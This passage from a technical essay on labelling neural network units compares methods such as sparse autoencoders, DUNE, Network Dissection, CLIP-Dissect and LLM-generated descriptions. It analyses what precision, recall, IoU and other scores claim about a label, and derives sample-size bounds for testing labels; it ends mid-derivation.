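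The autoencoder does not rebuild the original values exactly, so a claim about a sparse autoencoder feature is relative to the autoencoder as well as to the detectors and D. Another training run can produce different features. Adler and colleagues also object that diagrams built from such features show which features influence which others on a particular input, but not what function the network computes or how it computes it.

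### Splitting one neuron into parts

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides a polysemantic neuron into sub-units that add up to it exactly, treating the neurons in the previous layer as the detectors. It collects the inputs on which the neuron is most active and records how much each detector contributed to the neuron on each input (the detector's value times its weight). It then groups inputs with similar lists of contributions, and each group becomes a sub-unit. A weight that matters mainly to one group goes to that group's sub-unit, and the sub-units share the other weights equally.

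For example, suppose a neuron has weight 1 on each of five inputs: fur, tail, strings, pegs and brown. It responds to brown dogs through fur, tail and brown, and to violins through strings, pegs and brown. The dog sub-unit then has weight 1 on fur and tail, the violin sub-unit has weight 1 on strings and pegs, and they split the weight on brown equally, with 0.5 each. For a brown dog, the sub-units give 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the neuron's sum of 3. The violin sub-unit is still slightly active, so it needs a threshold to fire only for violins.

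Bağcı and colleagues compared several methods on DINOv2, an image model. Their coherence score measures how much a unit's most activating inputs resemble each other. Label fit measures how well a one-concept description predicts the unit's value across the whole probing dataset, the images used for the comparison. The last two columns show how well DINOv2 classifies images when the method's reconstructed values replace the originals, and how much of the variation in the original values the method reproduces.

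| What carries the label | Coherence | Label fit | Accuracy (%) | Variation reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE sub-units | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

Among the autoencoders here, the one that preserves the model's values almost perfectly has features less coherent than the original neurons. DUNE avoids this trade-off, but its 100% is guaranteed, because any way of dividing the weights, even a random one, gives parts that add up to the original sum. The evidence that DUNE divides them sensibly is in the first two columns, which come from the people who proposed the method. When they asked three AI models to judge coherence instead, an older method called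 semi-NMF came first and DUNE second, although semi-NMF reproduces only 57% of the variation.

DUNE is also more consistent than the autoencoders. In repeated runs on the same data, its sub-units had an average similarity of about 92%, compared with 87% for an autoencoder designed for stability. However, DUNE splits each neuron separately, so sub-units of different neurons can represent the same concept.

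### Reading features from the signs of weights

All the methods for finding labels so far involve running the network on inputs. Adler and colleagues try to avoid this by looking at which weights are positive, negative or zero, an approach they call combinatorial interpretability.

Their introductory example is a layer with yes-or-no inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, which has to compute "x₃ and x₆" among other things. Neurons 4 and 10 each have weight 1 on both x₃ and x₆ and a bias of −1, so each computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. In the table of weights, the columns for x₃ and x₆ are identical, with a positive entry for neurons 4 and 10 and zeros elsewhere. Someone who sees the matching columns can infer that the layer combines these two inputs. The set of neurons that the two inputs share is a code for the feature "x₃ and x₆".

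Codes can overlap, which makes individual neurons polysemantic. Suppose neuron 4 also belongs to the code for "x₂ and x₄". If only x₂ and x₃ are on, neuron 4 is active although neither AND is true. Neuron 10 stays at zero, so the average over the code for "x₃ and x₆" is 0.5 instead of 1. The code is therefore more reliable than neuron 4 alone.

Adler and colleagues found such codes in small networks that had learned logical formulas by ordinary training, and they used the weights to work out what some of these networks computed. As the formulas grew, the codes no longer fitted into the layer and accuracy broke down. Most of the networks had only one hidden layer, and all the tasks were logical formulas or closely related tasks, so how well the method would work in a large language model remains an open question.

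Even if it works there, it can show only what a unit computes. Whether a label such as "dog" is accurate still depends on D.

### Whole states as carriers of meaning

Something larger than a direction can also carry meaning. In *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) attach meaning to whole states of a network, where a state is the values of all its neurons at one moment. They aim to define what it means for a network to encode a set of logical statements.

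The definition has three parts. The first is an encoding map, which assigns to each state a set of interpretations, each specifying which basic statements are true and which are false. The second is the set of states the network ends up in after repeated updates, which can be one fixed state or a cycle. The third is an aggregation function, such as union or intersection, which combines the interpretations of those states into a single set. If this combined set is not empty and all its members make the given statements true, the network is a neural model of the statements. If the combined set also determines exactly what follows from the statements, the network is a semantic encoding of them.

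In one example, two neurons stand for the statements A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a weight of −1 on its own previous value and a weight of −1.5 on the other's, and it outputs 1 if its sum is at least zero. From (0, 0), both sums are 2, so the next state is (1, 1). From there, both sums are 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network returns to (0, 0). The other two states lead to (1, 1), so the network always ends up alternating between "both true" and "both false". The network's meaning is the union of these two interpretations, so it encodes the statement that A and B are either both true or both false.

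In the framework of *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025), hidden units have no meaning of their own, since two states that differ only in their hidden neurons must have the same interpretations. The paper explains that people add hidden units for computational power without intending them to mean anything, though it may be possible to derive a meaning for them from neighbouring neurons. However, the definition lets the analyst decide which neurons count as visible, so an analyst could make the dog unit visible and assign it the statement "a dog is present".

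Another version of the framework uses some neurons to pick out an object and another neuron to represent whether a predicate is true of it. In an image classifier, the objects are the possible inputs. The labrador and the goat at the gate produce the same readings, so they would be one object, and "dog" would have to be true of both or neither. In versions with truth values between 0 and 1, "dog" could have a value of 0.90 for that object.

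It is hard to say which encoding maps are acceptable. If a network always ends up in the same state, a map can assign that state to the rules of chess, or to any other consistent set of logical statements, and the network then encodes them. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this with the philosopher John Searle's remark that, on a loose enough definition of computing, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar. They suggest that a good map should preserve some structure of the logic and help explain how the network learns its data, but acknowledge that nobody has found general conditions for this.

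PAC semantics is less exposed to this problem because an annotator decides what counts as a dog by looking at the scene, and the unit has to match those decisions on inputs from D. We can't make the wall a dog detector by redefining its states after the dogs have appeared. But we can still choose the concept too freely. "A scene that makes this unit fire" has perfect precision and recall but explains nothing, so a useful label has to describe the scene without mentioning the unit.

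The two accounts also measure different things. d'Avila Garcez and Odense use "fidelity" for how close a network comes to modelling a set of statements, even if those statements are false of the world. If Valiant's rule "grass ⇒ green" is wired into a network, brown grass during a drought lowers the rule's (1−ε)-validity, but the network's fidelity to the rule can still be perfect.

### Do single units hold human concepts?

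Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people do not use. In his view, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

He finds the evidence weak for both conditions. For the first, he examines a 2017 study by Bau's group that compared units in image networks with regions that people had marked. The study measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the unit and the concept overlap divided by the total area they cover. Even the best examples it showed reached only about 30%, and a unit needed only 4% to count as a detector. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". For the second condition, he cites follow-up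 work in which removing units reduced accuracy on the affected categories by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Other researchers found that networks trained to have less selective units sometimes performed better.

I think the best reply is to concede much of this and claim less. On the conditional reading, a label means only that the concept is probably present when the unit fires, and a low IoU does not refute that. A unit that fires only on dogs' noses could have perfect precision for "dog" and an IoU of 5%, because noses are a small part of a dog. An IoU of 5% does not support the label either, since a unit that fires almost everywhere could have the same score. Freiesleben's second condition concerns how the network uses the unit, and a label can be accurate without meeting it.

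One can also reply that Freiesleben is looking for concepts in the wrong kind of unit, since he allows that networks may store them across many units. Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE sub-units in a model that writes captions for pictures. To remove cake from a caption, they suppressed the sub-units that contributed most to the model answering "yes" when asked whether there was a cake. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of the other things in the picture than when they suppressed original neurons or autoencoder features. This is evidence that the sub-units have some of the functional role that Freiesleben asks for. But his challenge was to find individual units whose removal destroys a concept's role in prediction. The test suppressed several sub-units together, so it doesn't show that removing any one of them would do this.

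## How a label is found and what each score asserts

Labelling a unit is a search. The labeller starts with the unit f, a set C of candidate concepts and a probing dataset. Yan and colleagues write the search as

label = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c)

where sim is a score for how similar the unit's values are to the concept's values over the probing dataset. Most published methods fit this form. They differ in the score, in where the concept values come from, in the choice of dataset, and in whether they compare single pixels, single words or whole inputs.

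The search returns a label even if nothing in C fits. If the only candidates at the park gate were "cat", "bicycle" and "pram", the search would probably label the dog unit a cat detector, because a few cats on leads make it fire. Requiring a minimum score can prevent this, but a sensible minimum depends on what the score measures.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the search for labels in image networks, and many later methods build on it. It is the study whose low IoU scores Freiesleben criticises. Its probing dataset, Broden, merges several image collections in which people had marked what the pixels show. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The candidate labels are 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes.

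A unit in these networks produces a value for each position on a coarse grid over the picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that it fires at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the grid to the size of the picture to get a mask of the pixels where the unit fires, then computed the IoU between this mask and each concept's mask, adding up the pixels over all pictures. The concept with the highest IoU became the unit's label if that IoU exceeded 0.04.

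It is easy to work out what a score of 0.04 guarantees, because IoU depends only on precision and recall:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

IoU can never exceed precision or recall, so a label that passes has both above 0.04. This is a weak guarantee, because a precision and recall of 1/13 each, or about 8%, give an IoU of exactly 0.04.

The rule can also reject a label that has perfect precision if the concept covers far more of the pictures than the unit does. For example, it can reject "dog" for a unit that fires only on dogs' noses.

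Human raters judged the labels more favourably. They looked at the 15 image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image network, here trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, raters had agreed with a human-written label for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few labels for what such early units respond to. But the raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most, so their verdicts measure precision at a very high threshold and are weak evidence about IoU.

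Bau, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether there is more reason to label single units than arbitrary directions. They replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The next layer could undo this rotation exactly, so it need not change the network's output. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network, the original units matched Broden's concepts much better than random directions did.

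### Formulas instead of words

Network Dissection labelled unit 106 of another scene network "bullring". The unit also fires on volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but a search restricted to single concepts can return only one of these concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the candidate labels to formulas that join Broden's concepts with "and", "or" and "not".

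There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas kept the ten best, combined each with further single concepts, and repeated the process with the ten best results. The IoU for unit 106 rose from 0.05 for "bullring" to 0.12 for a formula of three concepts and 0.17 for one of ten. The ten-concept formula amounts to "sports field, except football fields". The mean IoU over the units of the network's final convolutional layer rose from 0.059 to 0.099.

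Some increase was inevitable because a search that allows ten concepts also allows one, so its best score on the same pictures can't be lower. With more candidates, one is also more likely to fit the sample by chance.

The formulas are more useful for seeing what kind of unit one is dealing with. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. One unit's formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". These terms seem unrelated, but the pictures showed that the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Someone who had only the formula could easily have called this unit polysemantic.

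Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here they counted a unit as firing whenever its value was above zero. Unit 473 had one of the highest IoUs they show, 0.586. Its formula was true when the first sentence contained a noun and the second contained none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". They classify this unit as "unclear", which is right because the formula must be true of most sentence pairs. A unit that fired at random on 60% of inputs would have an IoU of about 0.58 with any concept present in 95% of them, so an IoU of 0.1 for a rare concept can be much better evidence that a unit detects the concept than an IoU of 0.58 for a common one.

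Another way to test a label is to use it to predict the network's mistakes. Unit 39 of the language network fires when the second sentence contains "nobody", and it makes the output "contradiction" more likely. Mu and Andreas took a pair about women preparing a meal and changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The new sentence does not contradict the first, but the network classified the pair as a contradiction. Mu and Andreas call such inputs copy-paste examples, because in pictures the edit is often a pasted patch. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the scene network's output to "clean room", as the formula for one of its units had suggested.

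These successes support the labels, but an edit changes many units at once. A unit that fires for non-blue water contributed to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the network answered "grotto", but so did several other networks whose units they had not labelled. The cause may lie in the training photographs these networks share. Finding out what a single unit contributes requires changing its value directly.

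### CLIP-Dissect

Marking pictures pixel by pixel takes a lot of work, and adding a concept to Broden requires more of it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the human annotators with CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists, so the similarity between a picture's list and the list for "dog" indicates how well the word fits the picture.

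The labeller computes this similarity between each picture in the probing dataset and each candidate word, records the unit's average value on each picture, and then picks the word that best matches the unit. The pictures need no labels, and the candidates can be any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

Their preferred score builds on the formula

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

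where t is a word, B is the set of pictures that strongly activate the unit, and λ is a weight that the labeller chooses. The first term is high if t fits the pictures in B. The second makes up for how rare t is, so that a word like "object", which fits almost any picture, does not win every time. In the version they settled on, each picture belongs to B to some degree between 0 and 1.

The first term is stricter than precision because it multiplies the probabilities for each picture, so one poor match can give a low score to a label that fits all the others. Suppose B has ten pictures and CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on each. The product is 0.35. If one probability drops to 0.01, the product drops to 0.004, whereas the average only falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

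Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose correct labels are known. Given Broden's pictures and concepts, it found the exact class name for 58% of 267 output units in a scene network, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which also used the human labels. For 500 randomly chosen hidden units, which have no known correct label, evaluators found the description a good match in about 65% of cases.

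CLIP is now the annotator, so its standards and errors are part of the claim.

### Descriptions written by language models

If a description can be any sentence, C contains too many candidates to score them all. A language model can instead generate a few candidates from the inputs that most activate a unit. The remaining difficulty is turning a sentence into concept values.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the solution that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. A second language model, the simulator, receives the description and a text but has no access to the unit. It predicts how active the unit will be at each token (a word or part of a word), and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The simulator replaces the annotator, and a different simulator might predict different values from the same description.

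A polysemantic unit often needs more than one sentence to describe it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write several descriptions for each neuron. GPT-4o first drafts explanations from texts that strongly activate the neuron, then splits these explanations into sentences that each state one condition. A clustering program groups similar sentences, and GPT-4o rewrites one sentence from each group in up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the method keeps the best of the eight.

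Liu and colleagues tried this on four layers in each of three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They found an average of about five descriptions per neuron in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in the other two. Rewriting raised the average correlation in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, to final values between 0.39 and 0.66. Even a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity unexplained. They tested only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so the results may not hold for neurons that are active less often.

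The numerical comparison was between NeuronScope with and without the rewriting stage, so it doesn't show how much better the method is than others. The highest score among up to forty versions may also be partly due to luck, so a fair final score needs texts that weren't used to choose the version.

Several descriptions of a neuron may not always mean several concepts. An older method described one neuron in Llama as responding to the names of certain American towns, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often with a university nearby. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and any town. These are nested versions of one idea, and counting them as three meanings exaggerates how polysemantic the neuron is. The descriptions also make very different claims. If the neuron fires at "Rolla" and a few dozen other town names, it has high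 recall and low precision as a detector of "Rolla", but low recall and high precision as a detector of any town.

### What the scores claim

The choice of score matters most when a concept is rare, a case Yan and colleagues include in their simulations. Suppose the concept is "flamingo" and the unit's threshold makes it fire on 5% of pictures.

| | Flamingo present | No flamingo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
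| Unit fires | 0.0009 | 0.0491 | 0.0500 |
| Unit does not fire | 0.0001 | 0.9499 | 0.9500 |
| Total | 0.0010 | 0.9990 | 1.0000 |

Among 100,000 pictures, 100 show flamingos, and the unit fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 4,910 pictures without flamingos.

We can add two more candidates to see which label each score would lead to. Suppose something pink appears in 6% of pictures and the unit fires on three quarters of these, or 4.5% of all pictures. "Colourful" applies to half of all pictures, including every picture on which the unit fires.

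| Score | What it measures | "Flamingo" | "Pink" | "Colourful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often unit and concept agree | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.550 |
| Recall | How often the unit fires when the concept is present | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.100 |
| Precision | How often the concept is present when the unit fires | 0.018 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| IoU | How often both are on when at least one is | 0.018 | 0.692 | 0.100 |
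| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and how often the unit is silent without the concept | 0.925 | 0.872 | 0.550 |
| Correlation | How closely the two vary together | 0.123 | 0.811 | 0.229 |

Accuracy is the validity of the equivalence reading, which says little about rare concepts. Even "volcano", which is never present, would score 0.950.

A labeller who maximises recall would choose "flamingo". The recall of 0.90 supports the claim "if there is a flamingo, the unit will probably fire", which is true and could be useful to someone who wants to miss as few flamingos as possible. It doesn't support the claim people usually have in mind, "if the unit fires, there is probably a flamingo", because the probability of a flamingo when the unit fires is 0.018. Maximising balanced accuracy would also give "flamingo", since the unit doesn't fire on about 95% of the pictures without one. The other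 5% still outnumber the flamingo pictures on which it fires by more than fifty to one.

Precision is highest for "colourful". Every picture that activates the unit in this example is colourful, but the label leaves out most of what is distinctive about the unit, because half of all pictures are colourful. IoU, accuracy and correlation all favour "pink". Like accuracy, IoU measures how often the unit and the label agree, but it counts only pictures where at least one of them is on, so the many pictures with neither can't inflate it. If "colourful" were the only candidate, though, its IoU of 0.10 would easily pass Network Dissection's minimum of 0.04.

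CLIP-Dissect's score could select any of the three labels, depending on λ. If precision stands in for p(t | B), λ = 0 gives "colourful", λ = 0.5 gives "pink", and λ = 1 gives "flamingo". With λ = 1, the score depends on how much more common the concept becomes when the unit fires. Flamingos become 18 times more common, from 0.1% to 1.8% of pictures. The unit's firing is therefore evidence of flamingos, although about 98% of the pictures that activate it contain no flamingos.

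Correlation has the advantage that it can use the unit's graded values without a threshold. But it is not the probability that a statement is true, so it doesn't translate directly into the kind of claim PAC semantics uses. After choosing a label by correlation, one can still pick a threshold and report the precision and recall at that threshold, along with how common the concept is.

### Measures that disagree about the same unit

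Real units show the same disagreements. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to thousands of hidden units in AlexNet, this time trained to recognise objects. They used about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

At a high activation threshold, unit 1199 in a late layer detects monarch butterflies with high precision but low recall. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of 0.98. An earlier study called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. The collection had 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the recall at this threshold was only about 0.05. The unit's value was zero on 72 of the monarch photographs.

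Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold that best balanced including monarchs with excluding everything else. Far more of the monarchs were above this lower threshold, but about 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. As with the flamingos, this happened because monarchs were rare, making up less than 0.2% of the photographs.

Another popular measure compares the unit's average value on one class, μ₁, with its average on all other photographs, μ₀:

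selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

In the next layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on this index for some class, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their top 60 photographs. The index does not depend on how rare the class is. For the flamingo table, where the averages are 0.90 and 0.049, the index is 0.90, although the precision is 0.018.

The measures could even give different objects for the same unit. For one unit, Gale and colleagues generated artificial pictures that activated it as strongly as possible, and all the participants who saw them identified them as dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

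Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. The PAC reading leaves less to disagree about. At unit 1199's top-60 threshold, "if the unit exceeds the threshold, the photograph shows a monarch" is a good claim about those photographs, but "if the photograph shows a monarch, the unit exceeds the threshold" is a bad one. At a lower threshold, the second claim is good and the first is bad. The phrase "monarch detector" suggests that both claims hold at the same threshold, and no such threshold exists for this unit.

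### Testing the scores

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, most of which used one or two scores with no stated reason. They then tested and compared 18 scores and variants.

Their tests start from a concept that fits a unit well and change its labels so that it fits worse. In the missing labels test, they delete a random half of the concept's positive labels, which makes it too specific, like "black cat" for a unit that fires at all cats. In the extra labels test, they double the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too general, like "animal" for a dog unit. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in each test, both on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

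They also checked how well each score separates right from wrong labels for units with known concepts, mostly output units. A result of 1 means that every right label outscored every wrong one, and random guessing gives nearly 0. They swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's firing. The following table gives the results for real units, using the names as defined above.

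| Score | Falls when labels are missing (%) | Falls when labels are added (%) | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half the sample from top inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |

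Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary over many thresholds) passed. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The score from CLIP-Dissect passed with some settings and failed with others.

A simulated unit shows why accuracy fails. Suppose it fires on 0.1% of inputs and matches its concept perfectly. If we delete half of the concept's positive labels, the unit and the labels disagree on 0.05% of inputs, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a change to count. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to this effect of rare concepts.

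Precision and recall fail for a different reason. Adding labels can never lower precision, because every input that had the label still has it. Similarly, if the unit fires whenever the concept is present, deleting labels leaves recall at 1. This is correct in PAC terms, since "animal" is at least as precise a label for the dog unit as "dog" is. The tests therefore show that precision alone is a bad way to choose between labels, but they don't show that it is a bad way to state the guarantee for a chosen label.

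The last row of the table matters for language models, where running a simulator on a large sample is expensive. Bills and colleagues, among others, therefore took half of their sample from the inputs that activate the unit most and the other half at random. This favours labels that are too general. For the unit in the flamingo example, the correlation of "colourful" rises from 0.23 over all pictures to about 0.61 when half the sample comes from pictures on which the unit fires, while that of "pink" rises only from 0.81 to 0.88. The labeller can correct for this bias by weighting each sampled input to restore its true frequency.

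A score that passes the tests may still be unreliable in other cases. Adding a constant to all of a unit's values can change the cosine similarity a great deal, even though the unit still responds to the same things. Cosine similarity had also worked poorly for finding labels in CLIP-Dissect, though there the concept values came from CLIP rather than from ground-truth labels. The check on known concepts relied mostly on output units, which training pushes towards a named class, so hidden units may behave differently.

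Many studies measured only precision because it takes less work to estimate than recall. To estimate precision, people need to look only at inputs on which the unit fires. To estimate recall for "flamingo", they would have to search about 1,000 random pictures for each flamingo. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used one of the scores that passed. They suggest estimating precision by having people rate the pictures on which the unit fires, and recall by generating pictures of flamingos and measuring how often the unit fires on them. The two numbers would give an F1-score with a reasonable amount of work. But this recall would be measured on generated flamingos, so it would apply to D only if the unit responds to them as it does to the flamingos in D.

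## How many inputs a test needs

A label is a claim about D, but a precision of 0.90 on a probing dataset describes only that dataset. Nobody sees all of D, so a tester has to know how far the score on a sample can be from the score on D. This gap depends on the number of inputs, the number of candidate labels and often on how rarely the unit fires, but not on the size of X.

### One label, chosen before the test

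Suppose somebody proposes the label "dog" before the test begins. The tester takes n independent inputs from D and records the share p̂ on which some statement about the unit and the label is true, for example that the two agree. If p is the probability that the statement is true on D, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ r) ≤ 2e^(−2nr²)

where r is the error the tester will tolerate. To keep the probability of a larger error below δ, it is enough to have

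n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2r²)

With r = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 738 inputs. Halving r quadruples n, while dividing δ by ten adds only about 460 inputs. That number is enough both for the dog unit, whose X has eight members, and for a unit in the digit recogniser, whose X has 2⁷⁸⁴. Juba's algorithm needs only ln(1/δ)/(2r²) inputs, or 600 here, because it only has to bound the error in one direction at a time.

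Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of p, so it requires more inputs than necessary when failures are very rare. If a label fails on a fraction q of the inputs that fire the unit, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. This drops below 0.05 once q exceeds roughly 3/n. So if the dog unit fires 60 times and there is a dog every time, the failure rate could still be 5%. Supporting a precision of 0.99 takes about 300 firings without a failure, while Hoeffding's inequality with r = 0.01 would require more than 18,000.

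Published tests of single labels are often much smaller. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a language model judges each label on four passages where a sparse autoencoder feature is active and four where it is not. A label that succeeds on all four active passages could still have a failure rate of about 53%. The paper averages its scores over 1,000 features, and this average can be a good estimate for the whole collection, but it gives very little support for any one label.

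### The best of 1,000 labels

Labellers usually choose among many candidate labels. If they score 1,000 candidates on the same sample, and each score has a 5% chance of being off by more than r, about 50 scores may be that far off. Picking the highest score then favours labels whose scores are too high by chance on this sample.

The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Allowing each of the |C| labels a failure probability of only δ/|C| keeps the total below δ, which requires

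n ≥ ln(2|C|/δ) / (2r²)

For 1,000 labels and the same r and δ, n is about 2,120. For the 20,000 English words that CLIP-Dissect uses as candidate labels, n is about 2,720. The number of labels has little effect on n because it is inside the logarithm. For the guarantee to cover every unit in a layer of 2,000 at once, with 1,000 candidate labels each, the test needs about 3,640 inputs.

With 2,120 inputs, the chosen label's true score is very probably within 0.10 of the best label's. The chosen label's true score may be up to 0.05 lower than its sample score, and the best label's may be up to 0.05 higher. The chosen label scored at least as high as the best label on the sample, so their true scores can differ by at most the sum of these errors.

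Yan and colleagues prove this for scores in general. By their Theorem 3.1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every label's score on the sample is within r(δ/|C|) of its true score. Here r(δ) is the error that a single label's score exceeds with probability at most δ. Corollary 3.2 adds the factor of two for the chosen label. Since labelling is roughly the reverse of learning, they can use the argument from learning theory with labels instead of rules as the candidates. The simple version of the theory is more useful here than for training networks, because a typical list has far fewer labels than there are possible networks.

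The guarantee covers only how the chosen label compares with the others on the list, so that label can still be bad if nothing on the list fits the unit.

### Scores that use part of the sample

Precision is measured only on the inputs on which the unit fires, whereas accuracy is measured on all inputs. Estimating the precision of the best-scoring of 1,000 labels to within 0.05 therefore takes about 2,120 inputs on which the unit fires. If the unit fires on 1% of inputs, the test needs about 212,000 inputs in all. The ImageNet validation set, a common probing dataset, has 50,000 photographs. Such a unit fires on about 500 of them, so the estimate of its precision could be off by as much as 0.10.

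Running a network on 212,000 inputs is cheap, and people only have to look at the 2,120 that fire the unit.

Yan and colleagues derive an error bound for each of five scores. One score, AUROC, is the probability that a random input with the concept gives the unit a higher value than a random input without it. The table applies their bounds to a single label, with 100,000 pictures and δ = 0.05. The unit fires on 5% of pictures, the common concept appears in 5%, and the rare concept, the flamingo from the earlier example, appears in 0.1%. Each cell gives the effective sample size, followed by the error bound.

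| Score | Inputs that count | Common concept | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 100,000 (0.004) | 100,000 (0.004) |
| Precision | Unit fires | 5,000 (0.019) | 5,000 (0.019) |
| IoU | Unit fires or concept is present | 7,000 (0.016) | 5,010 (0.019) |
| Recall | Concept is present | 5,000 (0.019) | 100 (0.136) |
| AUROC | n × ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the concept's frequency | 4,750 (0.020) | 100 (0.136) |

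The quantities under the square root in the original formulas must be counts, as they are in the appendix that derives the formulas. The paper's summary instead defines them as fractions of the dataset. With fractions, the bound on this unit's precision error would be about 6 no matter how many pictures one collected, even though the error can never exceed 1.

Yan and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each kind of concept and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed below. Accuracy had the smallest error for both. For the rare concept, recall and AUROC had much larger errors than precision and IoU, consistent with the bounds. For the common concept, AUROC had a smaller error than precision, recall and IoU, even though its bound is slightly worse. This can happen because the bounds cover the worst case. In another simulation, with 1,000 candidate labels, the gap between the chosen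 label and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

They suggest using such results to choose a score that suits the available data. However, an error bound is useful only if it is small compared with the differences between labels' scores. When concepts are rare, a good label and a useless one can differ in accuracy by only about 0.001, so an error bound of 0.004 is too large to tell them apart.

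Sometimes the effective sample is empty because a feature's concept never occurs in the test text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which evaluates tests of language-model features, required the concept to occur in at least 30 positions of the text. This requirement left 191 features untested. For 141 of them the concept never occurred, and for the other 50 it occurred at most 24 times.

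### Resampling the probing dataset

Small samples can make labels unstable. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on probing datasets of 100 to 50,000 photographs, one neuron's label changed between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

The method measures this instability with the bootstrap. It draws n inputs with replacement from a probing dataset of n inputs, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The labeller runs on this new dataset, and its result counts as one vote. After K rounds, the method adds labels to a set S, starting with the label that has the most votes, and stops when the labels in S account for at least t of the K rounds.

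A theorem then gives a lower bound on the probability that S contains the right label, c*. It assumes that c* is on the list of candidates and that its true score is higher than every other label's by at least some margin Δ. If all the sample scores are within Δ/2 of the true ones, c* wins the round. Theorem 3.1 therefore provides a bound p on the chance that a round goes wrong. For accuracy, it is

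p = 2|C|e^(−nΔ²/2)

With 1,000 labels, 50,000 inputs and a margin Δ of 0.02, p is about 0.09. With a margin of 0.01, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Nobody knows Δ in practice, and near-synonyms such as "dog" and "canine" can make it almost zero.

If S does not contain c*, then every round that voted for a label in S went wrong. Let k(S) be the number of those rounds. For independent rounds, this gives

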